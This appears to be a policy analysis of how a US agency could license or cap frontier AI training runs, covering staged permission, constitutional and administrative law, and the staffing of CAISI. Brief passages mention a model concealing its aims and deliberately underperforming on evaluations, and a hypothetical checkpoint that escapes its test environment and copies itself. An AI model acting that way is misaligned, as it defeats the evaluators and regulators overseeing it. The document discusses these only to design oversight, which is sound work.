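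### The comparison with drug approval

Advocates of licensing often cite the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a precedent. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue that directly copying the FDA's approach would suit frontier AI badly, because the regulated product is hard to define, the full range of possible harms is unknown, the risks may spread from one system or user to others, and many separate parties are involved in building and using a model. They think better testing methods could overcome some of these problems.

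A training licence also poses a timing problem, because the agency must decide before the model exists. By the time the FDA decides whether a company may sell a drug, people have taken it in trials. Even before the first human trial, the agency can review laboratory and animal results for that compound. No one needs FDA approval to make a new molecule in a laboratory, which is roughly the stage at which a training licence would apply. A release licence is much closer to drug approval.

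Drug trials start with small doses of the same molecule that larger doses contain, whereas a small AI model is a different object from the large model its developer wants to train. Small models can show a trend, but the large model may have an ability that every small one lacks.

An AI model also changes more after approval than a drug does. A pill in a pharmacy is chemically the same as the pill in the trial, whereas a developer can give a model new tools, further training or more computation to work with. Carpenter and Ezell's problem of defining the product is especially serious for a capability cap, because the agency has to know which version must stay below it.

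### Permission in stages

An agency could avoid having to settle everything in advance by approving a run one step at a time. Avin, in *AI Regulation*, a blueprint that Shahar Avin drew as a flow chart, sets out how this could work:

1. The developer assesses the risk from the model's expected capabilities. An auditor reviews the assessment, and the developer reports it to a national regulator.
2. A low-risk model leaves the scheme. A high-risk model needs permission, and training a very high-risk one is a serious crime.
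3. With permission, the developer trains a small test model and submits it to outside evaluators.
4. If the test model raises no alarm, the developer trains larger ones step by step and sends checkpoints to the evaluators along the way.
5. If a model shows unexpected risks at either stage, the developer must stop, tell the regulator, publish a warning and fund research into the behaviour.

The ban in step 2 is a real cap on capability, but it relies entirely on a forecast. Avin leaves the regulator to define the risk categories.

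The later steps make better use of the evidence because forecasts improve a good deal when they extrapolate less far. For Larkspur's 96-day run, a test model with a hundredth of the compute, about the minimum for useful forecasts in the study of pass rates, would take less than a day on the same chips. By day 22, Larkspur would have completed 23% of the main run, the point by which *Universal scaling law* had the checkpoints it needed for MAI-Base-2. The agency could then compare the original forecast with real results while three quarters of the compute was still unused.

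Staged permission would catch an ability that grew faster than the developer had predicted, as long as it grew gradually. It would also expose a developer that had understated its forecast to get its licence. It would limit the damage from a mistake, because a model could pass the ceiling by at most one step before somebody tested it. Smaller steps would give more protection but require more tests. A test at every doubling of compute from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP would mean about seven tests.

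However, tests of an unfinished model can understate what the final model will be able to do. A checkpoint from the middle of pre-training has not had the reinforcement learning that may provide much of the final model's ability. The gap between the two versions of Mythos Preview suggests how much a later checkpoint can add. Evaluators could reduce the error by giving each checkpoint some post-training and plenty of computation before they test it. That takes time, and the human trials needed to measure how much a model helps people with biology could last longer than Larkspur's whole training run. The agency would have to pause the run for months or rely on quicker, weaker tests. A pause would delay the model, though Larkspur could use the chips for other work in the meantime.

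Avin lists dangers that the blueprint does not address. One is that deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its makers want while concealing other aims, could appear without warning between two steps. Such a model might also deliberately do badly in the tests that decide whether training continues. Avin also lists the use of models for national security and misuse by unknown groups with large resources.

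Under Avin's rule, a developer stops training when something unexpected happens, so it could keep training a model that became exactly as dangerous as predicted. To enforce a ceiling, the agency would have to set in advance a level at which training ends, whatever the forecast. The Center for AI Policy's 80% rule set such a level, though a developer could get a permit to go past it.

ARI would have developers write their own conditions for stopping into safety plans that must meet federal standards. If the government disputed whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would halt until they resolved the dispute. In an emergency, senior officials could stop development immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they went to court, where they would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. ARI also bases its standards on what models can do, "not hypothetical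 or supposed capabilities". An agency with these powers could act on a bad result from a checkpoint, but it would struggle to refuse a training run because of a forecast of what the model might be able to do.

A halted run also leaves its latest checkpoint behind. If Larkspur stops on day 60, it still has a model that has completed more than half of its planned training. Larkspur, or anyone who stole the model, could finish the training later with much less compute than a new run would need. An agency that relied on stages would therefore need authority over the stored weights as well as the training.

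## Whether the law would let an agency refuse

A developer with billions of dollars at stake would almost certainly sue if it were refused a licence, so even an agency with excellent forecasts would have to defend its refusals in court. The agency's chances of winning would depend heavily on the reason it gave for refusing.

Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary developer, applies for a licence to train a model with 10^27 FLOP. The agency might refuse because Larkspur's safeguards are insufficient, in which case Larkspur can improve its security or its tests and apply again. US agencies routinely refuse applications on such grounds, including those from makers of aircraft and medicines. Or the agency might refuse because nobody may train a model this large, which would leave Larkspur no option except to train a smaller one. This second kind of refusal is closer to a ban, and a judge would look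 harder for proof that Congress wanted one.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark 2025) analyses AI licensing in detail and concludes that the Constitution constrains it but does not rule it out. MIRI supervised the work and calls it a starting point on a subject outside the MIRI team's expertise. The paper mostly covers refusals based on safeguards, so some of its conclusions need adjusting for a capability ceiling.

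### Clear authority from Congress

A federal agency has only the powers Congress has given it, and Mark finds that none has the power to restrict frontier models in general. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, writes voluntary standards and cannot enforce them. President Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act, which exists to secure supplies for national defence, but Mark doubts that this law could support limits on AI. The export controls of June 2026 also rested on a strained reading of an older law.

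A vague new law might not be enough either. Suppose Congress told an agency to "ensure the safe development of frontier AI". A safeguards refusal fits those words easily. Larkspur would challenge a ceiling refusal by arguing that Congress had asked for safe development, not an end to development above some size.

The major questions doctrine would help Larkspur. It requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before deciding a matter of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court relied on it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency require the "best system of emission reduction" at power plants, and the agency had read this as permission to shift electricity generation from coal to other sources. The Court held that the agency could not use those words to make coal plants run less, though nobody disputed that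 it could make them run more cleanly. An AI agency with a general safety mandate would be in much the same position if it tried to cap capability.

More recently, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency law that let him "regulate" imports. Six justices held that the law did not authorise tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Only three of them relied on the major questions doctrine. Justice Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result by an ordinary reading of the text, as the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *Learning Resources v. Trump* explains. A loosely worded AI law could therefore fail even before judges who dislike the doctrine.

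From 1984, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, until the Supreme Court ended this rule in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a law means. If an agency took "unsafe" to include "very capable", a judge might find its reasoning persuasive but would not have to accept it.

Congress cannot leave the whole question to the agency, because it has to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's choices. A law that let officials cap AI capability at whatever level they liked would invite a legal challenge. A stated purpose and a list of factors to consider would probably be enough to meet the requirement.

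A ceiling would be safest from legal challenge if Congress wrote the prohibition into the law itself. The law might forbid anyone to start a training run above 10^27 FLOP, forbid the agency to license one, and set a formula for lowering the limit as algorithms improve. Larkspur could not then claim that the agency had exceeded its powers, and would have to argue that Congress had no power to pass the law.

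### Whether training is speech

Larkspur's best-known constitutional argument would be that a training licence violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The argument has four steps:

1. Courts have treated some computer code as speech.
2. Training a model is expressive too, because the developer chooses its data and its values.
3. A rule that makes people get permission before they speak is a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unlawful.
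4. The government can overcome that presumption only with proof of grave and immediate harm, and a forecast is not proof.

The first step comes from a case brought by Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. Export rules required him to get the State Department's permission to share it, and the department refused permission for both the source code and a paper describing the method. Bernstein sued and won. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations.

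The victory is weaker than its reputation because the opinion has no legal force. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, recounts that the Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, after which the government settled. Other courts have still borrowed the opinion's reasoning. One of them, the Second Circuit, held in 2001 that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did.

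In February 2026, the Third Circuit ruled on a challenge to New Jersey's restrictions on sharing designs for 3D-printed guns, brought by Defense Distributed, a company that publishes them. The court accepted that code could be protected speech but found that the company had not provided enough facts to show that its own code was expressive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026). Larkspur would likewise have to provide facts showing that a training run is expressive.

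Model weights have a weak claim to First Amendment protection. Rozenshtein points out that they are billions of numbers that even a skilled engineer cannot read, and that they serve mainly to tell a machine what to do. The code that controls training has a stronger claim because engineers write it and discuss it with one another, and Mark thinks the First Amendment probably protects it. But if an agency refused Larkspur a training licence, Larkspur could still publish that code but could not run it on 300,000 chips.

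#### The developer's choices

Supporters of the second step look at the model's makers rather than its weights. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that choosing training data, alignment goals and guardrails is a form of editorial control, which the Supreme Court protected in *Moody v. NetChoice*. Özden (2026) compares Anthropic, in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, to a web designer whose wedding sites the Court treated as pure speech. Anthropic's staff write a constitution for Claude and train the model on it, so Claude can be seen as expressing what they wrote.

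These are good arguments against a government that wants to decide what values a model should have. They are much weaker against a limit on compute, because Larkspur could still write any constitution it liked and train a smaller model on it. Similarly, a film-maker's right to make a film about a war does not include a right to set off real bombs.

Barthold also relies on the public's right to receive information. Rozenshtein accepts that users may have such a right, since the government could not simply ban the sale of a video game. Someone could argue that the right extends to the output of a larger model that would answer questions better than any existing one. No court has decided whether it covers the output of a model that has not yet been trained.

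#### The test a court would apply

If a court treated training as speech, the result would depend largely on how Congress had defined the ceiling. Judges apply strict scrutiny to laws that single out particular subjects or opinions. Such a law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. A law that applies regardless of content has to meet only intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial relation to an important interest.

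A limit of 10^27 FLOP applies equally to a model trained on poetry and one trained on virology, so a court seems likely to apply intermediate scrutiny. A limit on capability is more open to challenge. If the agency measures capability by asking a model how to culture a pathogen and grading its answers, a court might decide that the law targets certain text. Mark thinks there is a real chance that courts would see safety tests in general this way. A compute limit is therefore easier to defend under free-speech law, even though it becomes outdated faster than a ban on an ability.

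The danger might justify even a law that did target content. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups any training, including training in how to resolve conflicts peacefully, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack. Mark expects the reasoning to carry over to AI that helps people make biological weapons, but warns that loss of control may strike some judges as too abstract. Most supporters of a ceiling worry chiefly about loss of control, but in court they would have to rely on the danger of biological weapons, which is easier to prove.

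The requirement of immediate harm in step four comes from cases about publication. In 1971, the Supreme Court found that the government had not justified its attempt to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. In 1979, a lower court did stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how to build a hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material. Mark notes that the judge in that case knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas AI had not yet shown comparable destructive power.

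The safest design under the First Amendment, of those Mark considers, is a licence with clear standards, quick decisions, access to a court and the burden of proof on the government. Mark thinks outright bans on development come dangerously close to the kind of restraint that courts nearly always reject. That concern is justified for a ban on research or on publishing results but seems overstated for a limit on the size of a computation, though a developer would certainly cite it against such a limit.

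Dean Ball, who argued for regulating companies instead of models, is looking for lawsuits that could strengthen the developers' side. In a remark quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Ball dismisses "code is speech" as inadequate and asks which facts would best show that creating frontier AI is protected expression. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software is speech, so any prediction about how courts would treat training is tentative.

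### Reasons and deadlines

An agency must also give reasons for its decisions. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", for instance because officials ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts their own evidence. To refuse Larkspur a licence over its safeguards, the agency would need to identify what was wrong with the company's plan and show that it had held other applicants to the same standard.

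A dispute over Anthropic shows how closely a judge may examine an agency's reasons. The Defense Department had to submit the documents that justified its labelling the company a supply chain risk. On the first page of the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that "the record is slim". The judge permanently blocked the designation, though MeriTalk reports a different outcome in another court and expects further appeals.

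If an agency chose the ceiling itself, it would have to justify the number. Larkspur's lawyers would ask why 10^27 was too dangerous and 9 × 10^26 was not, and would quote the agency's own experts on how poorly compute predicts dangerous abilities. The agency could answer that every limit has to fall somewhere, as a speed limit does, but it would still need evidence for setting it in that general range. Congress does not have to meet this standard, so if the law sets the number, the agency only has to show that Larkspur's run exceeds it.

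#### The time it takes to change a rule

A compute ceiling has to fall as algorithms improve, and federal rule-making is slow. For an important rule, a White House office can take up to 90 days to review the draft, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the office can take another 90 days to review the final version. That is up to 240 days, not counting the time officials need to write the rule and answer the comments. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, it falls about 4.5-fold in 240 days, so a ceiling set in the draft would be about 4.5 times too high when it took effect.

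The agency would face another delay whenever it wanted different information from developers. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency needs approval to ask ten or more people or companies the same questions, and the steps Mark lists for getting approval add up to 268 days.

Mark recommends that Congress exempt AI licensing from White House review and from public comment. This would save months, but outsiders would lose the chance to point out mistakes, and a mistake in a ceiling could stop a whole industry. A formula in the law seems better for routine reductions. Each year the agency would apply the formula and publish the new number, and it would need a full rulemaking only to change the formula's inputs.

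#### When the agency misses a deadline

Congress can decide what happens if the agency fails to answer an application in time. OpenAI's blueprint would let the developer go ahead, while the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would generally make it keep waiting. Congress could also treat silence as a refusal, which the developer could challenge in court immediately.

If training counts as speech, an open-ended wait for a licence might be unconstitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors to decide promptly and to bear the burden of proving that a film was unprotected. The Court did not require the same of Chicago's park officials in 2002, because their permits for large events did not depend on what people planned to say. A compute licence looks more like those permits than like film censorship.

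A ceiling in the law avoids the problem because no official has to decide anything. A run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP would be illegal whether or not the agency had read the application. But the law must state that automatic approval never applies above the ceiling, or an understaffed agency could let through a run that Congress meant to forbid.

### Hearings and compensation

The Fifth Amendment's due process clause requires the federal government to follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's property. A licence that a company already holds can count as property, but the hope of getting one usually does not. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a lecturer on a one-year contract had no right to a hearing when the university chose not to renew it, because he had no claim to a second year. Larkspur would similarly struggle to claim a right to train a model above a published limit, though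 Mark warns that a developer might point to the money it had already spent preparing.

Stopping a run that the agency has approved is harder. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend a driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether the driver might be at fault. An agency that wanted to halt Larkspur on day 60 of a 96-day run would probably owe it a hearing too, unless the danger was urgent, since the Court has allowed officials to seize diseased food before hearing the owner. In a dispute over a ceiling, the hearing would mostly be about how to count the compute. Mark suggests that licences should expire unless renewed, so that no developer acquires a permanent right, and that the law should define what a developer can expect at each stage.

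A developer that is refused a licence might also demand compensation. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and a regulation can count as a taking. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, sets out two tests. A rule that destroys all of a property's economic value is normally a taking. If some value remains, courts apply the *Penn Central* (1978) test and consider the size of the loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing and the character of the government's action.

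Under a ceiling, Larkspur could still use its 300,000 chips, which cost about $9 billion at 2025 prices, for smaller runs, rent them out or sell them, so it would not lose its whole investment. Its best argument under *Penn Central* would be that it bought the chips before anyone proposed a limit. A developer that bought chips after Congress published a ceiling and a schedule for lowering it would have a much weaker claim. *TakeTok*, a comment in the University of Chicago Legal Forum, argues that the government owes no compensation even for banning a foreign web service such as TikTok, which is a heavier loss than being limited in the size of the next model.

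An order to delete finished weights would be legally riskier than refusing a licence, because it might destroy the whole value of a trade secret. Most plans for a capability ceiling avoid the largest legal claims by exempting existing models.

Musser's main concern is the trade secrets that companies have to disclose. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, in a case about data Monsanto had sent to the government to register its pesticides. An application to train a frontier model would contain many such secrets. The government could keep the files confidential, or at least avoid making promises of secrecy that it might later break. Musser also recommends sending disputes over compensation to arbitration first, which makes a court less likely to strike down the whole law.

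Developers have so far had little success with this argument. In March 2026 a federal court refused to block a California law that makes developers publish general information about their training data. The court found that Elon Musk's company xAI had not shown that the law threatened any trade secret. It also thought the law probably complied with the First Amendment, because it required disclosure only in a commercial setting, according to Reason (2026). xAI has appealed. More detailed questions could lead to a different result, but that would affect what an agency may publish more than whether it may refuse a licence.

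### An emergency halt compared with a ceiling

ARI's blueprint of August 2026 would instead have the government intervene only when it has evidence of danger. It would cover developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have started or finished a run of at least 10^26 FLOP. In an emergency, senior officials in named offices could halt a model's development, its use inside the company or its release. They could also order specific safeguards or recall a model already in service.

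If the government asked a court within 72 hours to extend the order, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case on a fast schedule. It would lapse if the court didn't rule within a fixed period. A developer could appeal if the court upheld the order.

Suppose examiners test a checkpoint on day 40 of Larkspur's run and find that it can break out of its test environment and copy itself to other computers. Officials stop the run that day and have until day 43 to go to court. ARI leaves the length of the fixed period open. Suppose Congress made it 30 days from the government's request, and officials filed on day 43. If the judge had not ruled by day 73, Larkspur could resume training, even though nobody had found the model safe.

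| | Safeguards refusal | Ceiling written into law | ARI's emergency halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government must show | The plan falls short of a known standard | The run exceeds the number | Substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm |
| What the developer can do | Improve the plan and reapply | Train a smaller model or dispute the count | Contest the evidence in court |
| If officials or judges are slow | Depends on the law | The run stays illegal | The halt lapses |
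| How long it lasts | Until the developer fixes the problem | Until the law changes | 72 hours, or longer if the government asks a court for an extension |

ARI's halt would be easier to defend in court than a ceiling because it is short, it responds to a particular danger, and the government must prove its case to a judge, much as film censors must under *Freedman*. Emergency exceptions in due process and compensation law would also help. The same features make the halt unsuitable for capping capability, because officials would have no grounds to act against a model that was extremely capable but well behaved.

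ARI has a separate rule that developers halt during a dispute over a safeguard. This could stop a run for longer, but, like a safeguards refusal, it lets the developer continue once it has fixed the problem. ARI's whole scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, whereas ControlAI and MIRI expect their limits to last for decades.

Congress could enact both a ceiling on training runs and a power to order emergency halts. The ceiling would forbid the largest runs without requiring proof that a particular one was dangerous, and the emergency power would cover smaller models that turned out more dangerous than expected. Congress would need to authorize each power separately and explicitly, because a court would be unlikely to read a permanent ceiling into a law written for emergencies.

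## Whether the agency would have enough expert staff

Even with a clear law, a licensing agency would need skilled staff to apply it. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues examined whether governments could carry out four popular proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They argued that a licensing agency would have to decide which models were safe enough before experts had agreed how to measure safety, and that few people in government had the skills to do it. They also worried that the burden of applying would favour the largest developers.

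CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, is the nearest thing the US has to such an agency, and its recent history supports them.

### CAISI's money and people

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The Commerce Department hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has filled in since. The unit has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, was among those who had left by July, according to *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique of staffing under the Frontier Act. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to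 White House* (2026) relayed a report that three more senior officials would leave the unit. By then it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

IFP, a Washington think tank, has estimated the resources CAISI would need for the work the Trump administration has given it. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 for a typical technical employee, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. With benefits and overheads, each employee costs about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $10 million pays for at most 28 people, with nothing left for computing or outside contracts.

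The table applies the same rate to the sums that Congress and the White House have considered. The last column is an upper limit because it assumes all the money is spent on staff.

| Source of funds | Amount | Staff at $350,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's appropriation, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | 28 |
| House Science Committee bill, June 2026 | $20 million a year | 57 |
| White House request, fiscal 2027 | $27 million | 77 |
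| IFP's estimate for a fully equipped CAISI | $84 million a year | 240 |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, draft | $100 million a year | 285 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | None authorised | 0 |

IFP estimates that CAISI's actual funds in 2026 were closer to $15 million, because CAISI also had a temporary loan from a federal technology fund. The White House wrote its 2027 funding request before Mythos Preview appeared.

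Spending more on CAISI has some support. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in January that it could "certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop (2026) reported. In June Representative Jay Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire.

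The Cato Institute thinks $100 million a year would cover CAISI's expected costs with a generous margin. That is probably right for a unit that tests models and writes standards. IFP's budget of $84 million includes $13.7 million for running tests and monitoring the field, enough for about 39 people. A licensing agency would also need inspectors for data centres, lawyers to defend its refusals and officials to hear appeals. IFP's estimate does not include any of these staff.

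Similar bodies elsewhere are larger, though none of them licenses training runs. By 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in total, but only one of its units worked on AI safety. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which handled the export controls on Fable 5, had a budget of $191 million in fiscal 2024 and several hundred employees. Most of them deal with goods other than AI.

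### The pay gap

Frontier developers pay far more than the government. The *Wall Street Journal* reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee, nearly eight times the salary in IFP's model.

The licensing proposals include measures meant to narrow this gap. S.5616, the Romney group's 2024 bill, would let its office hire, pay and dismiss up to 50 people outside the usual civil-service rules. The office could employ others on ordinary terms, and each of eight named agencies would have to lend it at least one person for a year or more. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill would allow pay of up to 150% of the base rate. Even if the 150% applied to the whole $195,200, which includes a supplement for working in Washington, the maximum would be about $293,000.

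S.5616 does not cap the salaries of its 50 specialists, but it authorises only $50 million and does not make the sum annual. At IFP's rate of $350,000 each, the specialists would cost $17.5 million a year, so the money would last less than three years even if the office hired no one else. If the office paid enough to compete with a frontier developer, at a cost of, say, $1 million per specialist a year, the money would last one year.

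Khan observes that special hiring powers like those Congress gave the federal semiconductor programme speed up recruitment but do not close the pay gap. Khan thinks pay would limit the agency more than computing would, because testing a finished model takes little computing compared with training one.

A government agency can hire some experts despite paying less than AI companies. The UK institute recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind while advertising technical salaries of up to about £145,000. Some people will accept much less money to do work they think is important, especially if they get early access to the best models. But an office that loses two directors in a year and stops publishing its research will struggle to recruit and keep staff, even if it raises pay.

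### How many reviews fifty specialists could complete

If S.5616's office filled all 50 special posts and divided the specialists into teams of ten, it would have five teams. If each review took 90 days, the longest the bill allows, each team would complete about four a year, and the office would complete about 20.

That figure is too high, because it leaves no time for holidays, training or writing the regulations and tests that the office must finish within a year. The bill also requires expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics, so each team would have only two or three people in each field. And a developer whose model is prohibited can demand a second review, which takes priority over new ones. If the office prohibited one model in five and every affected developer demanded a second review, the same 50 people could take on only about 17 new models a year.

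Whether 20 reviews a year is enough depends on how many models cross the threshold. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in the US. If each released a new model every three months, they would use the office's entire capacity. Kumar and Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, with more arriving each year than the year before. An office that opened at the start of 2026 could review about 60 by then, which would cover the lower forecast but less than half of the upper one.

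The number of models may also understate the examiners' workload. ARI expects them to face more developers, more kinds of risk, more versions of existing models that have been heavily fine-tuned, and more points at which each model needs checking. A rule that required a new review for every significant update would multiply the workload even if no new training run exceeded the threshold.

A training licence with checks along the way would need even more staff. At seven tests per run, as in the earlier example of staged permission, 20 runs a year would mean 140 tests, which would give each team about 13 days per test. That might be enough for automated hacking exercises, but it is far too little for a trial that measures how much a model helps people with biology.

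Enforcing a limit on training compute, measured in FLOP, would take much less expert work than enforcing a limit on capability, because a few engineers could check every applicant's calculations. The agency would still need inspectors to find undeclared training runs.

### When the agency does not answer

Suppose developers file 30 applications a year and the office can complete 20. The law has to determine what happens to the other ten.

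If developers may proceed when the office misses its deadline, as they in effect could under S.5616 and OpenAI's 2026 blueprint, ten models a year go ahead unexamined. The office could choose which ones to skip, and a sensible official would skip those most like models already reviewed. Applications that arrive together would also be a problem, because five teams can work on only five models at once. If eight developers apply in the same week, three will reach the 90-day deadline without a review, even if the office is idle for the rest of the year. A developer with a worrying model could deliberately apply when the teams were busy.

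If the agency's failure to answer counts as a refusal, the ten applications it doesn't reach each year wait. After three years there are 30 in the queue, and a new applicant waits 18 months for its review to start. The delay affects harmless models as much as dangerous ones. It also makes Guha and colleagues' concern about large developers more serious, because a start-up is less able to survive 18 months without a product.

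A long queue limits the number of models but not what they can do, though some supporters of a ceiling might see it as a cap and welcome it. The office could spend its 20 reviews on the 20 largest runs in the country and approve them all. Developers would also combine several small projects into one larger application, which would encourage the larger runs that a ceiling is meant to prevent.

The two rules also give companies different reasons to care about the office's budget. A developer benefits from a staff shortage under automatic permission, whereas automatic refusal gives it a strong reason to lobby for more examiners. It may find it easier, though, to lobby for weaker reviews. OpenAI is a partial exception, because it has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support even though its own plan would let developers proceed when CAISI is late.

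Congress could use both rules, letting runs just above the threshold proceed if the office missed its deadline and making those far above it wait for an answer. This would direct scarce specialists to the runs where a mistake matters most. The time-limited extension Khan suggests would help with a temporary rush, but not with a queue that grows every year.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Senator Graham held up as a model for AI in 2023, shows how much staff and money it can take to run a system in which applicants can't proceed without the regulator's approval. In the mid-2020s it had roughly 2,800 staff and a budget of a little under $1 billion a year, more than ten times IFP's figure for a fully equipped CAISI. The law requires it to recover nearly all of that money from the companies it regulates. It has charged applicants around $300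 per hour of staff review time.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews applications thoroughly and slowly. It accepted NuScale's small reactor design for review in March 2017 and finished the technical review in August 2020. It rarely rejects an application, because applicants usually answer its questions or withdraw. In January 2022, however, it rejected an application that Oklo had submitted almost two years earlier for another small reactor. The NRC said that Oklo had not provided enough information about possible accidents and the reactor's safety systems, and left the company free to apply again.

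The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's refusals mostly concern safeguards and evidence. It does not turn down reactors for being too powerful, so its record does little to predict how an agency would enforce a cap on AI capability.

The NRC shows that an agency with good staff and steady fees can make an industry wait for years, but it had decades to build up its knowledge of a technology that changes slowly. A review as long as NuScale's would make no sense for AI, because even a correct ruling would come when the model hardly mattered any more. At Epoch AI's best guess for the rate of algorithmic progress, other developers could match Larkspur's proposed model after three and a half years with about a three-thousandth of the compute.

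Politicians also lose patience with long waits. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. An AI agency with a growing queue could face a similar order much sooner, since its applicants are among the richest companies in the world.

Export licensing provides a second warning. Companies need approval from the Bureau of Industry and Security for many exports, and in the summer of 2025 turmoil at the bureau left thousands of applications unanswered. One US official told reporters that the backlog was the longest in more than thirty years. Exporters of ordinary goods had to wait because of management problems unrelated to the risk of their products.

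### Paying for examiners with fees

Money is the easiest part of the problem to solve, because the companies that train these models can afford to pay for the examiners. Split among five developers, IFP's $84 million a year comes to about $17 million each. That is less than 2% of the roughly $1 billion that MIRI estimates one training run of 10^27 FLOP would cost.

In January 2026 California's Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's fiscal adviser, assessed a proposed measure of this kind, which would create a commission for frontier AI. The office expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year and to recover most of that through registration fees, annual assessments and penalties.

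The FRONTIER Act authorises no budget or special hiring for its new office and gives it very little power to charge fees. The draft that preceded it offered $100 million a year and salaries above the federal scale. Within 180 days, the office would have to find its leader and staff and write the rules for developers' safety plans and for licensing private verifiers. *The frontier act barely creates its implementing office* expects "an unprepared, underpowered office" unless Congress revises the bill, and that seems right.

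Fees would not increase the number of experts, though. If only a few hundred people know how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, an agency with a larger budget would mostly hire them away from the UK institute, independent evaluators or the developers' own safety teams. Hiring from the safety teams could even make AI less safe in the short run. ARI would use the special pay and hiring powers of a national laboratory, which seems the most promising route because such a laboratory could also train people and keep them for a whole career.

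### Private auditors

Several proposals would have private firms do much of the examining. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill moved toward this approach. The FRONTIER Act would require each very large developer to retain a licensed verifier with access to its internal records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

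Private firms can pay more than the government and expand faster. But there are hardly any qualified private auditors, and Khan doubts that the US needs to create a pool of them. Federal agencies use private assessors to check the security of cloud services because there are too many services for officials to handle. There are only five frontier developers, so the government could audit them directly, perhaps sooner, and without relying on auditors whom the developers pay.

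ARI starts from the same position and brings in private verifiers gradually:

1. Government examiners do all the work.
2. A private verifier chosen by the developer examines each area of risk alongside the government.
3. Two private verifiers do most of the work, one chosen by the developer and one by the government, which keeps a share of the examinations for itself.

ARI thinks the government can maintain the necessary expertise and is more likely to struggle with the volume of work. If so, private verifiers would be valuable, but their help would come late. In the second stage, the government still examines everything and must also accredit and inspect the verifiers, so its workload rises. With five developers and ARI's five areas of risk, it would conduct 25 examinations per cycle on top of that supervision. Its workload would fall only in the third stage, and ARI admits that a healthy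 market in verifiers may never develop.

CAISI's troubles also suggest that ARI is too optimistic about expertise. An agency that has lost its best people cannot tell a good audit from a bad one. Under ARI's plan, officials would always decide for themselves whether a developer's safety plan was adequate, which requires the most senior staff.

### Reviewing models with AI

OpenAI's blueprint suggests that assessors could use AI in their reviews, and much of the work suits it. IFP notes that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's recorded reasoning to check whether it solved a problem properly, guessed until something worked or failed because the question was faulty. They also have to try many combinations of tools to find the best a model can do. AI agents could do both jobs day and night. If they cut the average review from 90 days to 45, five teams could complete 40 a year,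 which would clear the queue of 30 in the earlier example.

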